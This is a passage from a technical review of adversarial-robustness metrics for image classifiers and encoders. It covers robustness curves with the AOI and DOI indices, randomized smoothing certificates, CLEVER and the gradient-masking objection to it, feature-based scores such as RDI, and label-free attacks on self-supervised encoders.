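| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The frontier reaches zero at 10 levels, so attack A's 12 counts as 10. The areas are 5.5 for A, 5.75 for B and 5 for the frontier, and the area with no successful attack is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. A's AOI is (7.5 − 5.5)/(7.5 − 5) = 0.8, and B's is 0.7. Running both attacks gives an AOI of 1. The AOI is still 1 if every attack in a pool misses the same alterations, so a high AOI does not prove that the attack is close to the true worst case.

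### The defence frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

To rank models, Scionis and colleagues turn the construction round. They attack every model with the same set of attacks and keep, for each image, the largest distance that any model achieves. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model f is

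$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\mathrm{AUREC}(f)}{\mathrm{AUREC}_{\text{defence frontier}}}$$

where both areas run up to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero.

Suppose we compare the model in the example, whose distances are 0, 4, 6 and 10, with a second model whose distances are 3, 3, 4 and 4. The defence frontier has distances 3, 4, 6 and 10, with a mean of 5.75. The first model's DOI is therefore 5/5.75, or 87%, and the second's is 3.5/5.75, or 61%. But at a budget of two levels, the second model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the first only 75%.

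Since each area equals a mean distance, ranking models by DOI is the same as ranking them by the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that the attacks found.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries among attacks

Scionis and colleagues measure compute in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the model. Their pool has seven attack algorithms, including FMN and a minimum-norm version of APGD that they wrote, though only some work under each norm. Most can start from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong labels. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries, so running every variant of one algorithm could take 15,000 queries per image.

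To spend less, they chose runs with a greedy procedure, separately for each norm:

1. Begin with no queries for any run.
2. Consider raising the allowance of each run to every higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. For each possible rise, compute how much it would increase the AOI, averaged over a set of models, and divide by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the rise with the largest gain per query and return to step 2.
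5. Stop when the total budget is used up or no rise would help.

An increase that adds 0.6 points for 200 queries would therefore rank above one that adds 1 point for 500. In addition, a random restart can receive queries only if the algorithm's basic run has some, and a less likely wrong label cannot receive more queries than a more likely one.

The procedure may miss the best division of queries among attacks, but trying every division would take far too long. It produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the previous one, so an evaluator can stop early if a model looks clearly worse than a rival. The 4,000-query ensemble for ℓ∞ gives 800 queries to FMN, 800 to APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 2,400 to APGD with the DLR loss.

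### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 of the models to build the ensembles and held out the other 13. The average AOI on the held-out models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the first 17, so the choice of attacks carried over to new models.

AutoAttack gives no distances, so they ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models. The standard budgets are 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet under ℓ1, 0.5 and 3.0 under ℓ2, and 8/255 and 4/255 under ℓ∞.

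| Norm | Ensemble's AOI at least as high | Ensemble at least as strong at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy under the ensemble, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Under ℓ2, the ensemble improves substantially on AutoAttack. It reduced the robust accuracy of one ImageNet model, I3, to 15.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 20.3%. Extra computation does not explain the improvement, because even the 4,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models.

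Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger on average at the standard budget, although it used at most 6,691 queries per image on the held-out models. The ensemble's higher AOI under ℓ∞ is weaker evidence, because the differences are mostly less than a point and could be partly due to linear interpolation between AutoAttack's ten results. An evaluator who only wants the usual ℓ∞ figure gains little by switching to the ensemble.

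### Ranks that depend on the budget

Scionis and colleagues then ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of these moves may reflect tiny differences in accuracy, because most models keep nearly all their clean accuracy at very small budgets and all of them approach zero at very large ones.

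| Norm | Model | AutoAttack at the standard budget | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | C4 | 67.8% | 83.8 |
| ℓ∞ | C19 | 67.8% | 83.7 |
| ℓ∞ | C6 | 66.5% | 87.7 |
| ℓ2 | C19 | 71.1% | 59.5 |
| ℓ2 | C9 | 58.9% | 60.4 |

Under ℓ∞, C4 and C19 each have robust accuracy 1.3 points higher than C6 at 8/255, a difference of 13 images out of 1,000. But C6 has the highest DOI of all 20 models, and its average smallest harmful alteration is about 5% larger than theirs, so it must have higher robust accuracy at some other budgets. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair, I1 and I3, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget. From their figures, C6's curve must also cross those of C4 and C19, but the figures don't show whether they cross below or above 8/255.

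The ℓ2 case supports the DOI less clearly. At a budget of 0.5, C19 classifies 122 more images correctly than C9 does. The curves cross at a larger budget, and C9's average distance is about 1.5% larger. If an attacker cannot exceed 0.5, C19 is clearly the better choice, yet the DOI ranks it slightly lower. If much larger perturbations are possible, C9 may be better. The two curves would show the budgets at which each classifier is more accurate, which readers cannot tell from two nearly equal DOI scores.

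### Ranks that depend on the norm

A curve covers every budget but only one norm, and the ranking can change completely from one norm to another. These are the DOI ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
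| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C10 and C11 come from the same paper and share a network design, but their developers trained them against different norms. C6 leads under ℓ∞, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ1 budget is only 9.1%, compared with 52.0% for C8. Even C9, which was trained against three norms, is not strong under all of them. The ImageNet models were more consistent, with I4, I9 and I10 among the top four under every norm.

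Göpfert and colleagues explain part of this with linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the pixel values, with fixed weights w, and classify the image by the sign of that sum. An image's distance to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the sum divided by the ℓ2 norm of w for ℓ2 distance, or by the ℓ1 norm of w for ℓ∞ distance. Changing the norm used to measure distance therefore stretches or compresses a linear model's curve without changing its shape.

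However, the amount of stretching differs between models. For example, two classifiers with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can both give a four-pixel image a weighted sum of 1. The image is then at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from each classifier's boundary. Its ℓ∞ distance is still 1 for the first classifier but 1/2 for the second, because an attacker can change all four pixels at once. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. With non-linear models, changing the norm can also change the shape of a single curve.

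### Objections

The area under the curve gives weight to budgets that may not matter. Risse and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes and found that the closest pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.27 apart under ℓ∞. An attacker with that budget could turn one image into the other, so the original label would no longer be correct. The smallest distance was 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs and 0.88 for MNIST. The DOI covers budgets up to the largest distance that any model reaches on any image, with no cut-off where the correct label could change. An image with a distance of 40/255 adds as much to the area as five images with a distance of 8/255.

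McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, object that the area under the full curve includes accuracy too low to be useful. They count the area only up to the budget at which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 70%, a CIFAR-10 network trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained for larger budgets, whose gains came mostly where accuracy was already below 70%. By that standard, any advantage that C6 has beyond 8/255 would not count. But the threshold is also a choice, and they suggest 25% as a default for ten classes and 95% for a machine that sorts handwritten mail.

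In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) average the model's confidence in the correct label, instead of its accuracy, over a range of perturbation budgets. This can distinguish models with almost the same robust accuracy, but it also makes the score depend on the scale of the model's outputs, which does not affect robustness.

The DOI also depends on which models are in the pool, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a very robust model would raise the defence frontier and could lower every other score, but it would not change the order of the existing models because all scores share the same denominator. The scores can also change with the number of queries. C9's DOI under ℓ0 rose from 60.8 with the 4,000-query ensemble to 64.6 with the 12,000-query ensemble. Extra queries can only reduce the distances found, but C9's score rose because the defence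 frontier fell faster than its own curve. To keep scores comparable, Scionis and colleagues released a fixed pool of reference models.

A more serious limitation is that the pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues concede that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or use non-differentiable steps. On such defences, every attack in the pool could overestimate the distances, which would make the whole curve too high. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients and exposed the weakness of the k-winners-take-all defence. Gradient-free attacks could be added to the pool, since computing the frontier requires only a distance for each image, but the published rankings don't yet include any.

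## The case for scores that need no attack

Robust accuracy under a fixed budget and the robustness–perturbation curve both depend on a search for harmful changes to the input. A more thorough search lowers the score, although the model has not changed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this confuses the model's robustness with the strength of the attack, and that a measure of robustness should not depend on attack strength.

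Researchers have tried to avoid the search for attacks in two ways. Some prove that no alteration within a budget can change the model's answer for a given image. Others compute a number from the model's gradients or features that should be higher for more robust models. This number is only an estimate and doesn't guarantee robustness on any image.

### Certified accuracy through randomized smoothing

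Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact verification methods at the time could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units). The paper's own method works for networks of any size because it certifies a different classifier built on top of the network.

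Call the original network the base classifier f. To classify an image, the evaluator makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and runs f on each copy. The smoothed classifier g gives the label that f chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then gives the same answer for every alteration with an ℓ2 size below

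$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and f labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat", every other label gets at most 10%, so R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With 99% instead of 90%, R would be 1.16.

The proof works because a small alteration δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that the base classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes in this shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, an alteration of size 0.4 reduces it from 90% to 68%, and one of size 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where "cat" can lose its majority. The calculation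 uses nothing about f except the probability p_A, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the black-box property.

The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It is exact if f is linear, but g may withstand larger alterations if the boundary has a different shape. Sampling makes the bound more conservative. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, chosen so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the limit is only 99.993%, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

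The table gives their best results on 500 ImageNet images.

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certificates but lowers clean accuracy, so the best σ depends on the budget. The classifier in the first row has a certified accuracy of zero at a budget of 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify is 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. It may well be robust at that budget for many images, but this procedure can't prove it.

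Certified accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the proof, much as attacked accuracy depends on the quality of the attack. Two earlier teams had published weaker formulas for the radius, and when Cohen and colleagues applied these to the same ImageNet classifier, its certified accuracy was lower. A weak proof understates a model's robustness, which is a safer error than overstating it, as a weak attack does. The guarantee also covers only g, not f run without the noise.

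### When two bounds settle a ranking

A certificate and an attack on the same classifier, with the same images, norm and budget, bracket the exact robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}_A(\varepsilon)$$

A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Model 1 is therefore certainly more robust than model 2 on the test set if model 1's certified accuracy is higher than model 2's accuracy under attack. If the two models' ranges overlap, these scores don't prove which is more robust. Comparing only their certified accuracies, or only their accuracies under attack, never proves it either.

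The CIFAR-10 results from Croce and his co-authors, all for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, include one pair that this rule can rank.

| Model | Proven minimum | Maximum, from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained for certification | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 0% | 29.35% |
| PGD adversarial training | 0% | 44.04% |

The zeros mean only that nobody has certified the model. The small network is more robust than the one with bilateral adversarial training, and no future attack can reverse that order. The 58.6% originally reported for bilateral adversarial training would have put the two in the opposite order. The model with PGD adversarial training is probably the most robust of the three, but this is unproved because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 44.04%.

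Researchers who train networks for certification now report both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy, the first from certificates and the second from attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy for its models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The certificates come from a verifier that computes bounds on the network's outputs and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. But these networks have only seven layers, and the large networks at the top of RobustBench have attack results but no comparable certificates, so this method can't rank them.

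### CLEVER: an estimate from gradients

Weng and colleagues wanted a score for networks too large to verify. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image is from the nearest adversarial example. It starts from the margin, the score z_c of the predicted label minus the score z_j of a wrong one. If the margin can fall by at most L_j per unit of alteration, the wrong label needs an alteration of at least the margin divided by L_j to catch up:

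$$d^{*}(x)\;\ge\;\min_{j\ne c}\frac{z_c(x)-z_j(x)}{L_j}$$

L_j is the local Lipschitz constant, the size of the margin's steepest gradient within a chosen distance of the image. The bound holds only up to that distance. For ℓ∞ alterations, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A margin of 2 and a steepest gradient of size 400 would guarantee that no ℓ∞ alteration smaller than 2/400 = 0.005 causes an error.

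If L_j were known, this would be a guarantee. For a large network it is too hard to compute, so CLEVER estimates it from random samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image and compute the size of the gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest value.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 values. This is a standard distribution for maxima that has a finite upper end.
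5. Use the upper end as L_j and divide the margin by it. If the result exceeds 5, report 5.

To get a score that covers every wrong label, the evaluator repeats the procedure for each label and keeps the smallest result. One batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, so 500 batches would take about 42 minutes for one image and one wrong label. But Weng and colleagues found 50 or 100 were usually enough.

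"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" compared CLEVER scores with the distances that two attacks found on 11 networks. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the alteration needed to change a network's prediction, so its score should never exceed the size of an alteration that succeeds. For two ImageNet networks, it stayed within that limit on at least 96% of the images. For a third, Inception-v3, the score exceeded the distance found by one attack on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target label. The worst average result came from a small CIFAR-10 network attacked towards its second most likely label, where the average CLEVER score under ℓ2 was 0.599 but the attack needed an average distance of only 0.262.

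A score that fails as a bound could still rank models correctly. The next table compares the average ℓ2 distances from Carlini and Wagner's attack with the average CLEVER scores for four MNIST networks.

| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| Convolutional, no defence | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| Convolutional, with bounded ReLU units | 1.337 | 0.833 |
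| One hidden layer, no defence | 1.113 | 0.819 |

The undefended convolutional network ranks second under the attack and last under CLEVER. On CIFAR-10, the top two of the four networks swap places. These figures can't show which ranking is right, because the attack can overestimate distances and CLEVER can overestimate or underestimate them.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

CLEVER uses gradients, so gradient masking can mislead it just as it misleads PGD. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example in which every colour value is rounded to one of about 255 levels before a fragile network receives it. Image files already store colours at about this precision, so the rounding hardly changes the network's answers and leaves it as fragile as before. But the output now changes only in jumps between levels,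 so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with the rounding defences that RobustBench excludes. CLEVER therefore samples only zeros and gives the network the highest possible score.

The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp, which the theory allows. Random points still almost always miss the ramps. He adds that a computer's ordinary rounding errors can have the same effect. He concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not guaranteed to be a bound.

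In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for developers who know how their model processes an image. Such developers can apply BPDA, which ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network. With the second most likely label as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither masking step made the network appear more robust.

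They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities, which avoids the vanishing gradients that softmax can cause. But Goodfellow had also mentioned units inside the network whose gradients round to zero, and using the raw scores does not help with those.

The reply works if the evaluator knows which step hides the gradients and has a good substitute for it. Goodfellow had already granted that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. He objected that users get no warning when CLEVER fails, so they can't tell from a high score whether a model is robust or its gradients are masked. Studying each defence and choosing a substitute is also much the same work as designing an adaptive attack.

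### ROBY and RDI: estimates from features

Other scores don't use gradients. They measure how tightly images with the same label cluster in the features that a network computes just before its final answer, and how far apart the clusters for different labels are. The assumption is that a network with tight, widely separated clusters is more robust, because images in those clusters should be far from the decision boundary.

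*ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures the spread of each class, which is the average distance from its images' features to the class centre, and the distance between the centres of each pair of classes. It rescales these quantities to a common range, then scores each pair by adding the spreads of the two classes and subtracting the distance between their centres. The final score is the average over all pairs, and lower scores should mean greater robustness. Chen and colleagues report that ROBY matched the success rate of a strong attack on ten types of network in 1% of the time.

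Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, argue that this rescaling is a mistake. It uses each model's own smallest and largest distances, so two models' scores are on different scales. They also object that ROBY measures spread from a centre but separation between two centres, which gives separation too much weight. Their own score, the Robustness Difference Index (RDI), measures both from a centre:

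$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{\mathrm{InterD}-\mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\,\mathrm{IntraD})}$$

IntraD is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its class, averaged over classes. InterD is the average distance from the class centres to the centre of them all. If InterD is 10 and IntraD is 6, RDI is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. Multiplying all the features by a constant doesn't change RDI. The classes are the ones the model predicts, so RDI doesn't need correct labels.

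Song and colleagues tested RDI on five image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) and one dataset of spoken commands, with five to seven networks for each. For the image networks, they averaged the accuracies under four attacks: PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, Square Attack, and a normally one-step attack with a random start, which they ran for several steps. For the speech networks, they used one audio attack. On all six datasets, RDI ranked the networks in the same order as accuracy under attack did.

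ROBY did much worse. On CIFAR-10 it ordered only 8 of the 15 pairs of networks correctly, about as many as random guessing would. On MNIST it rated the two most robust networks as the two least robust.

RDI was also faster than PGD, taking 4.4 seconds on average compared with 133. ROBY took about as long as RDI with ten classes, but it compares every pair of classes, so on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it took 220 seconds while RDI took 9.

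### Weak attacks as the standard of comparison

RDI agreed perfectly with the attack results, but some of the attacks were weak, which makes the agreement less informative. On CIFAR-10, PGD had a budget of 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a colour value by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget. The networks kept between 9% and 27% accuracy, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Risse and her co-authors tested fell to 0% at a budget of 8/255, less than a third as large.

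The MNIST results are suspicious too. Song and colleagues' networks kept 20% to 49% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) reports that two undefended MNIST networks kept 0.7% and 2.8% under 30 steps of PGD at the same budget. The networks were different, but a gap this large suggests that a stronger attack would have brought Song and colleagues' networks much closer to zero. If their true robust accuracies are all near zero at this budget, RDI has almost no ranking to predict.

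Clean accuracy is an even simpler measure than RDI, and on two datasets it would have done nearly as well. It puts the six CIFAR-100 networks in the same order as RDI does, and on Tiny-ImageNet it swaps only one pair out of 21. Accuracy under attack counts images that the model already misclassified without an attack as errors, so a network with higher clean accuracy begins with an advantage. RDI did better than clean accuracy on the other datasets.

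Song and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised RDI for almost every network. But they compared each network with its own undefended version, so the result doesn't show that RDI can rank two adversarially trained models, as a leaderboard must.

RDI also has a limit that no choice of attack would remove, because it is computed only from unaltered images. One could add a step to a network that leaves the test images unchanged and garbles every other image. RDI would stay the same while robust accuracy fell to zero. Real networks are smoother than that, but their features can still change at very different rates as the input changes, and RDI doesn't measure those rates. It also doesn't account for the norm or budget of a perturbation. In the tests by Scionis and her co-authors, one CIFAR-10 model ranked first under ℓ∞ and sixteenth under ℓ2. RDI gives that model only one rank,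 which cannot match both.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of a large collection of image classifiers, shows how much a weak standard can distort a ranking. Switching from its usual attacks to AutoAttack lowered average robustness from 0.20 to 0.04, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.64 (1 would mean the same order). So a score that reproduced the first ranking perfectly would still have a correlation of only 0.64 with the AutoAttack ranking.

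Errors can also pass from one score to another that is validated against it. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes two new scores. One ranks CIFAR-10 models in the same order as CLEVER and the other in the same order as Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the paper concludes that the new scores can to some extent replace those two measures. The first score is validated against CLEVER, an estimate that was itself validated against attacks.

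If an attack's distances are much larger than CLEVER's, Weng and colleagues take this as a warning that a stronger attack may exist. That is a sensible use, though the gap could also mean that CLEVER's estimates are too low. *GREAT Score* (2023), which evaluates a model on images from a generative model, uses the RobustBench ranking as its standard, which is a better choice, and reports high agreement with it. It presents its score as a complement to attack benchmarks, which is easier to defend than replacing them. A score that takes little compute can help a developer decide which of a hundred candidate models to test with a proper attack.

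Yu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with an "intrinsic" score, based on the largest change in a model's output probabilities that any alteration within the budget can cause. But they search for that change by gradient ascent, which has a different goal from PGD but can fail for the same reasons.

### Jacobian scores on 6,466 networks

The largest test of such scores is in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023), and it covers far more networks than the tests of CLEVER or RDI. Jung and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack at several ℓ∞ budgets up to 8/255 on all 6,466 distinct designs from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image networks that share one training procedure. They checked whether two gradient-based scores could predict the resulting rankings.

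One such score is the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian J, averaged over a sample of images. J is a table of how fast each of the network's outputs changes with each colour value in the image, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A small alteration δ to the image changes the outputs by approximately Jδ, so a smaller norm should mean a more robust network.

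On CIFAR-10, the correlation was strong for FGSM and, at small budgets, for the other attacks. It failed to hold for those attacks at larger budgets, most of all for APGD. A second score, which measures how sharply the loss curves around an image, behaved similarly. This makes sense because the Jacobian describes the network only very close to the image. FGSM uses the same local information, while APGD recomputes the gradient as it moves away from the image.

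The same data show how much this can matter when choosing a model. Jung and colleagues searched for designs with high accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 1/255. Across 100 runs, the selected designs averaged 69.1% under FGSM, almost the highest value in the collection. Under APGD at the same budget, they averaged only 23.2%, while the best design reached 54.0%. A developer using a score that perfectly matched the FGSM ranking could therefore choose a network with less than half the accuracy available under APGD, the stronger attack.

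## The case for measuring representations without labels or a task

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both evaluate a classifier on one task. Many developers now start from an encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of features called a representation, and build their own model on its output. The same encoder may serve many tasks, so no single set of labels covers all its uses.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, argue that researchers should measure robustness in the encoder's own output. They say earlier work on robust encoders always tested them on a labelled classification task. The labels are specific to that task and can be incomplete, misleading or stereotyped, which may bias the result. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, add that such a test doesn't show whether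 the robustness comes from the encoder or from the classifier on top of it.

The proposal also fits a realistic attack. Anyone can download a public encoder, so an attacker may have white-box access to it even if the finished classifier is private. The attacker can alter a photograph of a cat until its representation resembles that of a dog photograph, and a classifier that uses only the representation may then label it "dog". Petrov and Kwiatkowska call this an impersonation attack. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, whose altered images are meant to fool any model built on the encoder, even after further training.

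### PGD without labels

Ordinary PGD raises a classifier's loss for the correct label. The label-free version replaces the loss with a distance d between representations. If f(x) is the representation of the original image x, each step of an untargeted attack is

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^k}\, d(f(x^{k}),f(x)))\big)$$

The attack pushes the image's representation as far as it can from f(x), while the projection Π keeps the image within the budget. The attack has to start from a random point near x, because at x itself the distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction to follow. A targeted attack picks another image t and steps against the gradient of the distance to f(t), which moves the representation closer to f(t).

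Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, had already attacked encoders without using labels, by raising their contrastive loss. This loss is low when two versions of the same picture, such as different crops, get similar representations and different pictures get dissimilar ones. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's attack needs only a distance and a gradient, so it also works on encoders trained in other ways.

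### Six measures

An attack on a classifier clearly succeeds when it changes the label. A shift in a representation has no such threshold, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska compare the size of the shift with the distances between other images' representations. Suppose an encoder gives each image a single number, and images A, B, C and D get 0, 10, 14 and 30. The strongest untargeted attack on A moves its representation from 0 to 6.

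The universal quantile is the share of image pairs that are no farther apart than the attacked image x̂ is from its original:

$$q(x)=\Pr_{u,v}\big[d(f(u),f(v))\le d(f(\hat x),f(x))\big]$$

Here u and v are random images. A has moved by 6, and only one of the six pairs (B and C) is that close together, so q is 1/6, or 17%. Lower values are better. Because q is a share, we can use it to compare encoders whose outputs have different scales.

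For targeted attacks they use the relative quantile, which is really a ratio. It gives the part of the distance to the target that remains after the attack:

$$\frac{d(f(\hat x^{\to t}),f(t))}{d(f(x),f(t))}$$

The arrow means that one image is attacked towards another. If an attack on A towards B also reaches 6, then 4 of the original 10 units remain and the ratio is 40%. A higher ratio is better.

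Neither quantile allows for crowding. A shift of 6 is harmless where images lie far apart and confusing where they lie close together. Breakaway risk is the probability that the attacked image ends up closer to some other random image x′ than to its own original:

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat x),f(x'))<d(f(\hat x),f(x))\big]$$

At 6, A is 6 from its original, 4 from B, 8 from C and 24 from D. Of the three other images, only B is closer than the original, so A's breakaway risk is 33%.

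Nearest-neighbour accuracy is stricter. It is the share of attacked images for which no other image in the dataset D is closer than the original:

$$\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\mathbf{1}\big[d(f(\hat x),f(x))\le d(f(\hat x),f(x'))\ \text{for all } x'\in D\big]$$

D′ is the set of images that the evaluator attacked. A fails this test because of B.

Overlap risk involves two attacks, one on each image of a pair, each aimed at the other image. It is the probability that the attacked t lands closer to the original x than the attacked x does:

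$$\Pr_{x,t}\big[d(f(x),f(\hat t^{\to x}))<d(f(x),f(\hat x^{\to t}))\big]$$

If the attack on B reaches 3 while the attack on A reaches 6, the two representations have passed each other. The adversarial margin measures by how much:

$$\frac{d(f(x),f(\hat t^{\to x}))-d(f(x),f(\hat x^{\to t}))}{d(f(x),f(t))}$$

For A and B it is (3 − 6)/10, or −30%. Overlap risk is simply the share of pairs with a negative margin.

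This argument depends on Petrov and Kwiatkowska's stated assumption that an altered image which looks the same as its original should stay closer to the original than to any other image, however similar.

### Center smoothing as a check without gradients

Gradient masking can defeat label-free PGD just as it defeats ordinary PGD, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska add center smoothing, which is related to the randomized smoothing used to certify classifiers. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and encodes every copy. The method then computes the radius of a ball in feature space that contains at least half of the noisy representations, with a stated probability of error. A smaller radius means that the encoder keeps similar inputs closer together. The calculation uses no gradients or labels. The evaluator converts the radius to a universal quantile to compare encoders.

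### No standard encoder was the most robust

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared six self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, and the features of an ordinary supervised ResNet50. All seven use versions of the ResNet50 design. For the label-free measures, they attacked 1,000 images or 1,000 pairs of images from PASS, a collection of photographs without people. They measured impersonation with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the encoder's frozen output. They attacked pairs of cat and dog pictures without using the probe, then checked how often the altered images fooled it.

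All figures in the table are percentages. "MOCO variant" is a version of MOCO trained to ignore misleading textures.

| Encoder | Probe accuracy | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Median margin | Average certified radius | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (supervised) | 74 | 0.120 | 92.5 | −18.6 | 38.9 | 89.9 |
| PixPro | 58 | 0.190 | 39.7 | 4.1 | 54.1 | 86.7 |
| AMDIM | 62 | 0.414 | 34.3 | 2.7 | 68.3 | 91.0 |
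| SimCLR | 67 | 0.039 | 45.6 | 1.2 | 54.0 | 88.6 |
| SimSiam | 63 | 0.146 | 40.7 | 1.6 | 61.7 | 80.6 |
| MOCO variant | 50 | 0.211 | 93.5 | −27.2 | 54.7 | 85.6 |
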